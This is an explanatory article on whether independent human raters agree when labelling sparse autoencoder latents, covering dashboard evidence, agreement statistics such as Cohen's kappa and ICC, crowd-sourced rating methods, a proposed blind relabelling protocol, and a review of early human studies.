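# Do independent human interpreters agree on what a sparse autoencoder latent represents?

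## What does a person do when labelling a latent, and what could two people agree on?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity with a few active entries from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Each entry is called a latent, or in many papers a feature. Training gives each latent only an index number, so someone has to work out what it responds to, usually by reading texts on which it is active and writing a short phrase, called a label, that describes what they share. Few studies have a design that could show whether two people working separately would write the same label, or even agree that the texts share something to label.

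### Why latents, when networks already have neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, but interpreting neurons one at a time often works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit like this, which responds to two or more unrelated things, is called polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each thing with a combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives examples of how polysemanticity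 could arise without superposition.

An SAE is an attempt to undo the overlap. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, the activation of latent number *i* is

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here *x* is the list of neuron activations at one token. The SAE subtracts a fixed offset *b_d*, then measures how well the remainder matches a learned pattern, row *i* of the matrix *W_e*. It adds another constant from *b_e*, which can be thought of as a threshold. ReLU turns any negative result into zero, so a latent's activation is zero unless the match is good enough, and above that point it grows with the match. To rebuild *x*, the SAE adds up one fixed direction per latent, each multiplied by that latent's activation. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt *x* and the total activation. The second penalty keeps most latents at zero on any given token.

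Bricken and colleagues obtained 4,096 latents from 512 neurons in the run they studied most closely, and their annotator found the typical latent far easier to interpret than the typical neuron. Many researchers switched to latents because of results like this.

That reason looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2023. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE latents. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, although they note that most interpretability tools still use learned features or directions. But neurons need labels as much as latents do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also argue for neurons,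 but concede that the verdict "polysemantic" can depend on what one chooses to count as a single concept. Two people may make that choice differently.

### A labelling session

The rater works from a dashboard, a page that gathers the evidence on one latent. The public website Neuronpedia hosts these dashboards and, by its own count, lets visitors search more than 50 million latents and other vectors. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes a typical page as having the texts on which the latent is most active, the output words it makes more and less likely, some statistics, and a box where the rater can type a sentence and see whether the latent responds.

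Most people start by reading the texts that activate the latent most strongly. They can usually guess a meaning within seconds, which is useful but can mislead them. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when the annotator reads only the strongest examples, because the other meanings appear at lower activations. So they divided the range from zero to a unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew texts from all of them.

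One of their own latents, which responds to Arabic script, shows how weaker examples can change a rater's guess. When its activation is above 5, about 98% of the tokens are Arabic script, but when it is barely active, only 25% are. Over the whole range the figure is 81%, compared with 0.13% in the training text. One rater will treat the weak activations on other text as noise and another will widen the label to include them, and both choices are defensible.

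Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found the same trade-off when a language model wrote the labels. When the model was shown only the top examples, its labels were often concise and specific but missed much of what the latent responds to. Showing it examples from every tenth of the activation range sometimes produced labels too broad to mean much. A person labelling from the same texts faces the same trade-off.

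The rater next looks at the output words. An active latent shifts the scores, or logits, that the model assigns to each possible next token, and the dashboard lists the largest shifts in each direction. For one latent from a dictionary of 131,072, Neuronpedia lists "Dashboard", "dashboard", "dashboards" and "DASH" among the promoted words, with shifts of up to 2.17. The suppressed words include "wine", "Bitter" and "bite", with shifts no larger than 0.36, and seem incidental. Even in a case that seems this easy, the rater has to go back to the texts to tell whether the latent fires on the word "dashboard" or just before it, in places where the word is likely to come next.

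Sometimes nearly all of a latent's meaning is in the words it makes the model produce. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it. A rater who reads only those texts may well give up on labelling it, while one who starts from the outputs can label it quickly.

In the study behind *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters first decided whether any explanation fitted the latent's behaviour, especially on its strongest examples. They typed the explanation if they had one and chose "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" for whether the latent was interpretable. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a usable definition of a good label in its instructions to a language model, as a concise phrase for a property that the activating samples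 have and the non-activating samples lack. "English prose" may be true of every activating text and still be a useless label, because it is also true of most of the non-activating ones. A label is over-broad if it covers many inputs that don't activate the latent.

### Verdict, label, prediction

The rater decides whether the latent is interpretable and, if so, writes a label for it. The label implies predictions about which new texts will activate the latent. Two raters can agree on interpretability, the label or the predictions without agreeing on the other two.

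In an invented example, two raters separately study the same latent. The latent activates most strongly on "Heavy snow delayed the flight by an hour" and "The couple postponed the wedding until spring". It activates more weakly on texts such as "The library stays closed until Monday" and "The road is shut for another week". It promotes the words "until", "pending" and "indefinitely". Both raters answer "Yes, interpretable". Rater A treats the library and road sentences as noise and writes "delay or postponement of a planned event". Rater B counts them as evidence and writes "something on hold or unavailable until later". Both raters then receive four new sentences.

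| New sentence | Rater A predicts | Rater B predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The judge adjourned the hearing until May. | active | active |
| The flight left three hours late. | active | silent |
| The pool is out of use this month. | silent | active |
| She bought a ticket for the museum. | silent | silent |

A study that recorded only the verdicts would report perfect agreement here. But the predictions match on only two of the four sentences, and one of those is the museum ticket, which is unrelated to either label.

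Differently worded labels can also lead to the same predictions. If the raters had written "postponement" and "putting an event off till later", their labels would share no words but sort the sentences identically. Two raters who both wrote "delay" could still disagree about whether it covers "She paused before answering". Anyone comparing labels has to decide whether the words, the meanings or the texts the labels pick out should match.

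Matching scores on a rubric can hide disagreement about the label. Under the rubric of Bricken and colleagues, the annotator first forms an interpretation, then rates how confident they are in it, how specific it is and how well the evidence fits it. All the ratings are relative to the annotator's own interpretation, so two people could give a latent the same high total while having different things in mind.

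Two raters can also agree on their predictions without understanding the latent. The "dashboard" latent is active on 0.003% of tokens, so two raters who always answered "silent" would agree completely and be right on 99,997 tokens out of 100,000. A useful test therefore needs near misses, such as the late flight and the closed pool, and a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

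Existing studies differ in which of these they measure, though they use "agreement" for all of them. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers separately rated interpretations written by an automated system. They agreed closely on how plausible the interpretations were, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.841, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. For the same items, they also judged whether the input and output sides of the latent were equivalent, shifted or broken apart, and there kappa fell to 0.576. Neither researcher had to write a label, so the study doesn't show whether they would have written the same one.

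*C²R* (2026) measures agreement between people and a language model on predictions of activation. Three people each made 450 predictions, covering 30 latents, and GPT-5-mini's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time. This result bears on whether the model can stand in for a human judge, but it does not show how often the three people agreed with one another.

### What "independent" and "blind" require

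Independence and blinding are both easily lost when people label latents. Two judgements are independent when neither rater learns anything the other concluded until both have answered. A blind rater also sees no earlier label and does not know which method produced the latent.

The dashboard itself is probably the most common way that raters see an existing label before writing their own. Many Neuronpedia pages show a machine-written explanation at the top left, and visitors can vote on explanations or add their own. A rater who opens the ordinary page has likely read an explanation before reading any evidence. Two such raters may agree because both accepted the machine-written explanation, which may be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found incorrect machine-written labels among the latents that did best at its classification tasks. In blind relabelling, a second person labels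 the latent from the evidence alone, which requires a version of the page without the explanations.

Labels also stop being independent when people discuss them. If several colleagues talk about a latent and settle on a label, it may well be better than any of them would have produced alone, but it counts as only one judgement. Bricken and colleagues thank co-workers who helped them explore latents at a "Feature Party", which is a sensible way to find interesting latents but doesn't show how often people agree.

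Raters may also be biased if they know what a study is meant to show. The Gated SAE study compared a new kind of SAE with a standard one, and a rater who hoped the new kind would win might answer "Yes" a little more readily for its latents. So the raters saw the latents in random order, without knowing which SAE, layer or part of the network each came from. The one exception was that, because of a debugging issue, they scored latents from the attention layers of one model separately, so they knew which part of the network those came from. The damage seems small, because they still didn't know which kind of SAE they were looking at, and that was the comparison that mattered.

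Hiding a latent's source from raters doesn't remove their existing beliefs. The blinded annotator in the study by Bricken and colleagues was Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, who had written the rubric with a colleague. Even when blinded, two people from the same team can agree partly because they share a rubric and an idea of what a good latent looks like. *From Input to Output* used two researchers with SAE experience, while *C²R* recruited people at a university and required only high-school-level English. A high match within either group may not carry over to the other.

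Raters usually see the same evidence too. If both read the same twenty texts, their agreement depends partly on those texts. Shone and Dunlap say researchers gave up on neurons partly because explanations change with the dataset. Giving each rater a fresh sample is a harder test, but if the labels then differ, it is unclear whether the people or the samples caused the difference.

### Why it matters whether a second person would write the same label

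Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by their machine-written descriptions, then used neurons to detect harmful text and to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. People use SAE latents in much the same way. Suppose an auditor reports that a "deception" latent was active while a model answered a question. The finding depends on that label. If a second person reading the same texts would have written "villains in fiction", the finding would be different and much less alarming. The auditor might still be right, but a label that only one person would write is weak support for a claim about a model, because nobody else could reach the claim from the same evidence.

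Specialists disagree in practice about what counts as a single meaning. For years the standard example of a polysemantic unit was a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 work that made circuits of such neurons a research subject, now thinks it detects a V-shaped contour that both share. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in one language model have one main job (a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation), but notes that the share varies with what one views as "one thing". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. These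 examples are neurons, but a rater using an SAE dashboard has to make the same judgement about each latent.

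## How is agreement measured, and what study design does it need?

Two raters who disagree about what counts as one meaning, as Cammarata and Nanda do, may still give most latents the same verdict. The obvious measure of how often their verdicts match is percent agreement, which McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, defines as the number of matching scores divided by the total number of scores. If two raters judge 100 latents and give the same verdict on 84, their percent agreement is 84%.

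Percent agreement is hard to interpret alone because people also agree by chance. *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data* (Hallgren, 2012) gives the example of two people who each call 10% of patients depressed at random. They would agree 82% of the time. Two raters who each called 90% of latents interpretable at random would also agree 82% of the time.

### Subtracting the agreement that luck would produce

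Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters got beyond luck, as a share of how far they could have got:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P_o* is the observed agreement. *P_e* is the agreement expected if each rater answered "yes" or "no" at random, at their own overall rates.

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 latents is interpretable, and most of their answers are yes. Both say yes to 80 latents, both say no to 4, and they disagree on 16. If the disagreements split evenly, each rater has said yes to 88. Raters answering at random at that rate would both say yes 77.4% of the time (0.88 × 0.88) and both say no 1.4% of the time (0.12 × 0.12), so the agreement expected by chance, *P_e*, is 78.9%. The actual agreement of 84% is about 5 points above chance, out of a possible 21, so kappa is 0.24.

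In a balanced set, both raters say yes to 42 latents and no to another 42. Each rater says yes to half of all the latents, so *P_e* is 50%. The 84% agreement is 34 points above chance, out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.68.

| | Lopsided set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 80 | 42 |
| Both say no | 4 | 42 |
| Raters differ | 16 | 16 |
| Percent agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78.9% | 50% |
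| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| One rater's "no" verdicts that the other shares | 4 of 12 | 42 of 50 |

Kappa reflects the difference shown in the last row. In the lopsided set, each rater rejects 12 latents, but the two raters have only 4 rejections in common. Someone deciding which latents to discard would get little help from this pair and a lot from the balanced pair.

If an SAE works as intended, raters will judge most of its latents interpretable. Percent agreement will then be high even if they disagree about which latents to reject. A second opinion is also most useful on the rejected latents, since an obvious latent, such as one for Arabic script, rarely needs a second rater to confirm it.

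Many statisticians think kappa is unfair to the pair in the lopsided set. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* argues that two raters may say yes to most cases because they correctly see that most cases are a yes, yet they get no credit for this in kappa. The results can look absurd. If the raters in the lopsided set had both accepted the 4 latents that they both rejected, they would still agree on 84%, but kappa would be slightly below zero. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar scenario.

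In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. They agreed 84.2% of the time on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, but kappa was only 0.042. One evaluator had classified all 57 trials as "individual". Zec and colleagues recommend replacing kappa with Kilem Gwet's AC1 statistic, whose estimate of chance agreement never exceeds 50%. AC1 for the same ratings was 0.881.

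For latents, this seems like a bad trade. AC1 would be 0.80 for the lopsided set and 0.68 for the balanced one, so the raters who can't agree on what to reject would get the higher score. In Zec and colleagues' data on the type of trial design, kappa was 0.230 and AC1 was 0.781. They explain that the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the usual one, so the low kappa reflected a real problem. A study of latents should report kappa along with the four counts, from which readers can compute whichever statistic they prefer.

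It should also give an interval, because kappa is very imprecise when verdicts are lopsided. Cohen's approximate standard error is

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{P_o(1-P_o)/n}}{1-P_e}$$

With 100 latents, the 95% interval for the balanced set runs from 0.54 to 0.82. For the lopsided set it runs from −0.10 to 0.58, which covers everything from no agreement beyond chance to fairly good agreement. With 400 latents in the same proportions, the lopsided set's interval would narrow to between 0.07 and 0.41. Zec and colleagues report a kappa of 0.042 with an interval from −1 to 1, which covers every possible value of kappa.

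Kappa can also be too high. If the same rater accepted the latent in all 16 disagreements in the lopsided set, that rater would accept 96 latents and the other 80, and kappa would rise from 0.24 to 0.29. It would rise even though the raters agreed on the same number of latents as before and one was clearly more lenient. Hallgren calls this the bias problem.

Many papers translate kappa into words, which adds little because the scales differ. A kappa of 0.68 is "substantial" on one scale Hallgren cites and "moderate" on the scale in *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research*. On another scale Hallgren cites, by the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, 0.68 barely passes the 0.67 needed for tentative conclusions.

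### Ordered answers and more than two raters

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. This is a poor fit for a scale such as the "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" of the Gated SAE study, where "Yes" against "No" is a bigger disagreement than "Yes" against "Maybe". Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement a penalty *w*, and compares the total penalty the raters incurred with the total that chance would produce:

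$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here *o* is the observed share of latents that got answer *i* from one rater and answer *j* from the other, and *e* is the share expected by chance.

Suppose two raters each give 60 latents a "Yes", 20 a "Maybe" and 20 a "No", and they match on 80 of the 100. Plain kappa is 0.64. If the penalty is the square of the distance on the scale, weighted kappa is 0.84 when all 20 disagreements are between "Yes" and "Maybe", and 0.38 when all 20 are between "Yes" and "No". If the penalty is the distance itself, the same two cases give 0.75 and 0.50. A weighted kappa reported without its weights is therefore hard to interpret, and it is not directly comparable with a plain kappa.

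Cohen's kappa only works for two raters. With three or more who all judge the same latents, Hallgren recommends averaging the kappas for every pair. Fleiss's kappa is for studies in which each item gets a new set of raters from a larger pool, as with crowd workers. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible than either because it works for categories, ordered scales and numbers, and can be calculated when ratings are missing, for example because a rater stopped halfway through the dashboards. It is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement between ratings of the same item to the disagreement expected between ratings drawn at random from the whole study.

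For numerical scores, such as points on a rubric, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between latents rather than from differences between raters or noise. An ICC of 0.80 means that 80% of the variation comes from the latents. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of ICC and ask researchers to report which one they used. One choice is whether raters have to give the same scores or only put the latents in the same order. If one rater always scores two points lower than another, they rank the latents identically but never give the same score. This is acceptable if a study compares which latents are clearer, but not if it counts how many latents pass a fixed mark.

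The ICC has a similar lopsidedness problem, which Hallgren calls restriction of range. Suppose the true clarity of latents in a mediocre SAE has a variance of 4 and rater noise has a variance of 1. The ICC is then 4/5, or 0.80. If the same raters score a better SAE, where nearly every latent is clear and the variance in clarity is only 1, the ICC falls to 0.50 even though the raters are no worse. So comparing agreement across two SAEs, or between neurons and latents, can easily mislead a reader who sees only the coefficients.

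### When the answer is a phrase

None of these statistics applies directly to labels, because a study first needs a rule for when two labels match.

The most natural method is to ask a third person whether two interpreters' labels mean the same thing, but this judge can be too generous. "Legal text" and "descriptions of court hearings" sound alike, but a latent that responds to contracts fits only the first. A judge who knows that both labels describe one latent will also be inclined to find a connection. To correct for this, the study can mix in decoys, which are pairs of labels from different latents, without telling the judge which pairs are real. If the judge calls 70% of real pairs and 20% of decoys "same", the corrected figure is (0.70 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 0.63. Kappa adjusts for chance agreement in the same way. Decoys from closely related latents are a harder test than random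 ones.

Deciding whether two labels mean the same thing is itself a rating, so it needs more than one judge. *Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation* describes a collection of texts rated for similarity and treats agreement among the annotators as the recommended test of the collection's quality. A study that uses a single judge to compare labels can't show whether other judges would reach the same decisions.

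Embedding similarity compares labels without a judge. A language model turns each label into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the similarity of two labels is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it measures whether the labels are about similar things, which they can be even when they pick out different tokens. For example, "the word before a negative number" and "the word after a negative number" pick out different tokens but share nearly all their vocabulary. Labels that open with the same stock phrase, such as "references to", can also score as more alike than they are. Conversely, "DASH" and "the start of the word for a car's instrument panel" may score low while describing much the same latent. The cut-off for a match is arbitrary unless the study also reports the scores of decoy pairs.

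The third method ignores the labels' wording and compares the predictions made from each label. A person or a language model reads each label and predicts which new texts will activate the latent. Labels that differ only in wording, such as "postponement" and "putting an event off till later", therefore count as the same. This method differs from a simulation score, which compares predictions from one label with the latent's real activations, because two labels can lead to identical predictions that are wrong.

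Predictions can mislead in several ways. Latents are inactive on most text, so the measure should be the number of texts that both labels pick out divided by the number that either picks out, not raw agreement. The choice of texts also matters, because labels that differ only on contracts will look identical in a sample without contracts. The predictor may also misread a label, or fall back on general knowledge when the label is vague. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) make the related objection that scoring latents through predictions from labels mixes up how good the label writer is, how good the predictor is and how interpretable the latent is. A low match between two people's labels is ambiguous in the same way, unless the study also checks how consistently the predictor handles one label given twice.

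A study could avoid free text by having raters sort latents into fixed categories, such as "punctuation", "a topic" or "a grammatical role". Polysemantic latents may need two categories at once, which ordinary kappa doesn't allow. *Measuring agreement among several raters* extends Fleiss's kappa to that case, and advises checking each category separately because one category can have a low kappa despite high agreement without the overall figure showing it. Fixed categories make agreement easy to calculate but lose most of the detail that makes a label useful, such as which topic a latent represents.

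The three ways of comparing labels fail in different cases, so it makes sense to use both predictions and human judgements tested with decoys. If judges call two labels "same" but the labels lead to different predictions, the pair is worth examining. Embeddings are probably best used only for finding hard decoys.

### Who rates what

Every statistic so far requires at least two people to have rated the same latents. In a crossed design, several raters judge the same set, while in a split design each latent goes to only one rater. Splitting is tempting because three raters can then cover three times as many latents for the same money.

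Agreement cannot be computed when each latent is judged by only one rater, and no later analysis can fix that. Suppose two raters work through separate random halves of a sample and each calls 80% of their latents interpretable. That shows they are about equally lenient. If both had judged the same latents, they could have agreed on anything from 60% of them, with no joint rejections, to 100%, and kappa could have been anywhere from −0.25 to 1. If instead one rater had accepted 90% and the other 70%, the random split would make this evidence of a difference in leniency. Without random assignment, the gap could instead reflect differences between the two sets of latents.

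A middle option is to have one rater judge everything and a second rater judge a random part. *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research* describes a coding tool whose developers did this with videos. A primary rater coded all of them, and one or two others coded at least 20%. This design is appealing for latents because a team that already plans to label 2,000 could have a second person relabel 400 and use those to estimate agreement on the full set, provided the 400 are drawn at random and the first rater doesn't know which ones they are.

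### What averaging does

Ratings from several people are more reliable than a rating from one, because individual errors partly cancel. If one rater's scores have reliability *R*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With *R* = 0.5 and three raters, it gives 1.5/2, or 0.75. A reliability of 0.5 means that noise contributes as much variance as the real differences between latents, say 1 each. Averaging three raters leaves the variance from real differences at 1 and cuts the noise variance to one third, so the reliability becomes 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. *Mapping social relevance in affective scenes*, a study in which each participant rated only some of the images, uses the formula in this form. The gain from each added rater shrinks quickly. Reaching 0.80 takes four raters, and reaching 0.90 takes nine.

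Averaging won't remove an error that all the raters share, such as one they picked up from the same machine-written explanation. It also works only for scores and yes-or-no votes, since written labels such as "delay of a planned event" and "something on hold" can't be averaged.

A study should therefore state whether it reports the reliability of a single rater or of an average across raters. Hallgren distinguishes the two and notes that the average's reliability is nearly always higher. In practice, one person usually labels a latent and others then rely on that label, so the single-rater figure is the relevant one. The formula can also produce a high reliability from a weak measure of agreement. *Understanding the influencing factors and mechanism of social compensation*, an interview study, applies it to the raw overlap between two people's codes, with no correction for chance. This turns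 an overlap of 80% into a reliability of 0.89.

### Noisy crowds and a model that chooses the questions

Crossed designs are expensive, and the cheapest raters make many mistakes. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to deal with both problems. It studied neurons in two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, rather than SAE latents. Instead of writing labels, each rater saw a machine-written label and 15 images, and selected the images that fitted the label. The study therefore measured agreement on how to apply an existing label.

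The aim was to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the labelled concept over a whole set of 50,000 images, including the many images on which the neuron is barely active. Having people check all 50,000 for one label would cost about $600. Checking a small random sample doesn't work well either, because most concepts are rare, and 180 random images may include no mountain goats, for example.

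Their solution is to choose images that are likely to be informative. Ideally, each image's chance of selection would be proportional to how much it contributes to the correlation:

$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar{a}_i \cdot \bar{c}_i|$$

The factor *a* is the neuron's activation and *c* is the presence of the concept, both measured relative to their averages. The value of *c* is unknown until the raters have answered, so SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, provides a guess. One fifth of the sampling probability stays uniform in case the guess is wrong. Each image is then weighted in inverse proportion to how over-represented it is, so an image that is ten times as likely to be selected as it would be under uniform sampling gets a tenth of the weight. This keeps the deliberately skewed sampling from biasing the estimate.

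Oikarinen and colleagues found that this cuts the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. The reduction depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In a test with 180 images per neuron, the average error fell from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, but stayed at 27% for those it recognised little better than chance. Applied to latents, the method would probably help least with the strange ones that most need human raters.

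The other half of the method deals with wrong answers. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, raters erred on about 23% of images. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule, rather than a majority vote, to compute the probability that the concept is present. Suppose that the concept has a 5% chance of being in an image before anyone rates it, and that three raters each err 23% of the time. If all three say yes, the probability rises to 66%. If two say yes and one says no, it is only 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. This is because, when a concept is this rare, two mistaken yeses are more likely than one mistaken no. They estimate that using Bayes' rule reduces the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3.

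Together, the two techniques cut the cost by a factor of about 40. The final study used 180 images per neuron and three raters per image at $0.004 a rating, or $2.16 per neuron-label pair, so 1,000 pairs cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) first presented the method in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, where they estimated larger savings for the two techniques, by factors of about 30 and 5. The expected error in the estimated correlation is still substantial, at around 25%, but it drops to around 20% if SigLIP's estimate for each image replaces the flat 5% as the starting probability.

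That last step needs care because it makes the result partly a model's judgement. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, SigLIP alone is about as accurate as 800 human ratings per neuron. Their study collected 540, so its human ratings are more accurate than SigLIP only when combined with it. Using SigLIP also changes the scores a lot. For the top-scoring labelling method on ViT-B-16, the same human ratings give an average correlation of 0.10 when the starting probability is flat and 0.25 when it comes from SigLIP. That method also relies on a SigLIP model. It ranked first either way, but with the flat starting probability its lead over the runner-up on ViT-B-16 could easily be due to chance.

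Agreement among the human raters, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.395 in a trial run on ten neurons with fairly unambiguous concepts. In the full study it was 0.274 for ResNet-50 and 0.191 for ViT-B-16. When three authors rated images for the ten trial neurons, it was 0.774. The gap between 0.395 and 0.774 is mostly due to who was rating, since the neurons were the same. The further drop in the full study is probably due in part to the labels, which included "Undetermined Selectivity", a phrase that no one could apply to a picture. Lopsidedness may also have contributed.

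The costs would be higher for latents in language models, because a worker can check 15 images in about 15 seconds but needs longer to read 15 passages of text.

### A protocol for blind relabelling

A study with two raters and 400 latents could run as follows.

1. Draw the latents at random from the whole dictionary. Exclude only those that almost never activate, by a rule fixed in advance, and report how many that removes. Latents that already have a good label, or that somebody found interesting, are likely to be easier than average. With lopsided verdicts, 400 latents give a margin of about 0.17 either side of kappa.

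2. Show evidence from the whole activation range, as Bricken and colleagues did, together with texts on which the latent is silent, some of them near misses. Remove the machine-written explanation. For a random half of the latents, give both raters the same texts, and for the other half give each rater a fresh sample. If agreement is much lower with fresh samples, the labels depend on the sample as well as on the person.

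3. Mix in 40 random directions as controls. Each is a randomly chosen pattern of activity in the model, with a threshold that makes it active about as often as a typical latent and a dashboard in the same format. Raters will find a story in some of these. If they call 30% of them interpretable, then 80% for real latents is less impressive than it sounds. Leave the controls out when computing kappa for the latents, since easy rejections would push it up.

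4. Repeat 40 of the latents later, unannounced. The human-animal interaction study had raters code 30 videos again after two weeks, because people's standards drift. The plan in *Strengthening evaluation and implementation by specifying components of behaviour change interventions* is stricter: raters hand back all their materials and repeat the task a month later. Someone who contradicts their own earlier verdicts can hardly be expected to match anyone else's.

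5. Let the raters practise together on latents outside the sample, then separate them. Each gives a verdict and, if it is yes, a label, and can't change either after submitting. Nobody compares anything until both have finished. In *Understanding the influencing factors and mechanism of social compensation*, the two coders adjusted and repeated their reliability test until the result was acceptable, so their final figure is not a measure of independent agreement.

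6. Write down the rule for a match before seeing any labels. Two new judges, who took no part in the labelling, sort the real pairs and decoys into "same" and "different", and the study reports their kappa too. Then test what each label predicts on new texts, with extra texts from the places where the latent or either label is likely to be active, and weights to correct for the skew.

7. Publish the four counts behind the verdicts, kappa with its interval, the results for controls and repeats, and every pair of labels. Give the share of matching labels out of all 400 latents as well as out of those that both raters labelled. If both label 320 latents and 240 of the pairs match, the match rate is 75% by the generous count and 60% by the strict one.

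Each rater would go through 480 dashboards, counting controls and repeats. At three minutes apiece that is 24 hours of work.

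## What did the best-known human studies of latents measure?

The best-known human studies of latents date from 2023 and 2024. They tested whether latents are easier to interpret than neurons, or whether one kind of SAE is better than another. The studies contain well over a thousand human judgements, but most used a split design, so they provide very little evidence about whether a second person would have made the same judgements.

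### One annotator and fourteen points

Bricken and colleagues wrote in October 2023 that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. The judgement in question was Adam Jermyn's. He scored 412 activation intervals, or bands of activation strength, taken from 162 latents and neurons. The rubric, which he wrote with Nick Turner, has six steps:

1. Form an interpretation from the promoted output words and from activating texts across the whole range. This earns no points.
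2. Rate your confidence in the interpretation, from 0 to 3.
3. Rate how well the highlighted high-activation tokens fit it, from 0 to 5.
4. Rate how well the promoted output words fit it, from 0 to 3.
5. If some output words don't fit, give 1 point if their effects are clearly separated in size from those of the words that do.
6. Rate how specific the interpretation is, from 0 to 3.

The maximum is 14 rather than 15, because a latent with full marks in step 4 has no misfit words and can't earn the point in step 5.

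The median latent interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which meant Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues considered latents scoring above 8 to be quite interpretable, but called this cut-off very subjective. It is also fairly low, because confidence, output words and specificity are together worth 9 points, so an interval could pass even if none of its tokens fitted the interpretation.

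The 412 scores average about two and a half per latent or neuron. Jermyn scored each interval against his one interpretation of the whole unit, so the scores for a unit are not separate opinions about what it represents. If a latent's intervals all score highly, his interpretation fits the latent at different activation strengths.

A gap of 12 points on a 14-point scale is much too large to come from careless scoring, but it could partly reflect Jermyn's standards. A rater who quickly calls a mixed set of texts unrelated will give many neurons a zero, even when a more patient rater might find something the texts share. The blinding may also have been weak, since a rater who expects neurons to respond to unrelated texts can probably guess that a unit that does so is a neuron.

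As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model, trained an SAE on the shuffled model and had those latents scored too. The human scores were lower for the shuffled model's latents than for the real ones, which makes the scores more convincing. Automated scoring by the language model Claude, however, gave the shuffled model the higher median. Part of the human result follows from the rubric, because latents in a shuffled model have no sensible output words, so they get no points in steps 4 and 5 and can't score more than 11.

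The median of 12 also excludes about 11% of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues left out 168 that were never active in 100 million examples and another 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million. They remarked that almost none of the very rare latents in their dictionaries are interpretable.

They published dashboards for the latents and invited readers to draw a random sample and repeat the exercise. In a commentary published with the paper, Neel Nanda reported that he had trained an SAE on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of its latents were interpretable. His result supports the general finding, but because he studied different latents, it doesn't show whether he would have interpreted Jermyn's latents as Jermyn did.

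### Several raters, no shared latents

The human study in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2024) had more raters. Five people judged latents from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged latents from Gemma-7B. Each Pythia rater judged one latent from each of 30 SAEs, for a total of 150 ratings. Six of the Gemma raters judged one latent from each of 24 SAEs, and the seventh judged two from each, for a total of 192 ratings. Both totals equal the number of latents judged, so each latent had exactly one rater.

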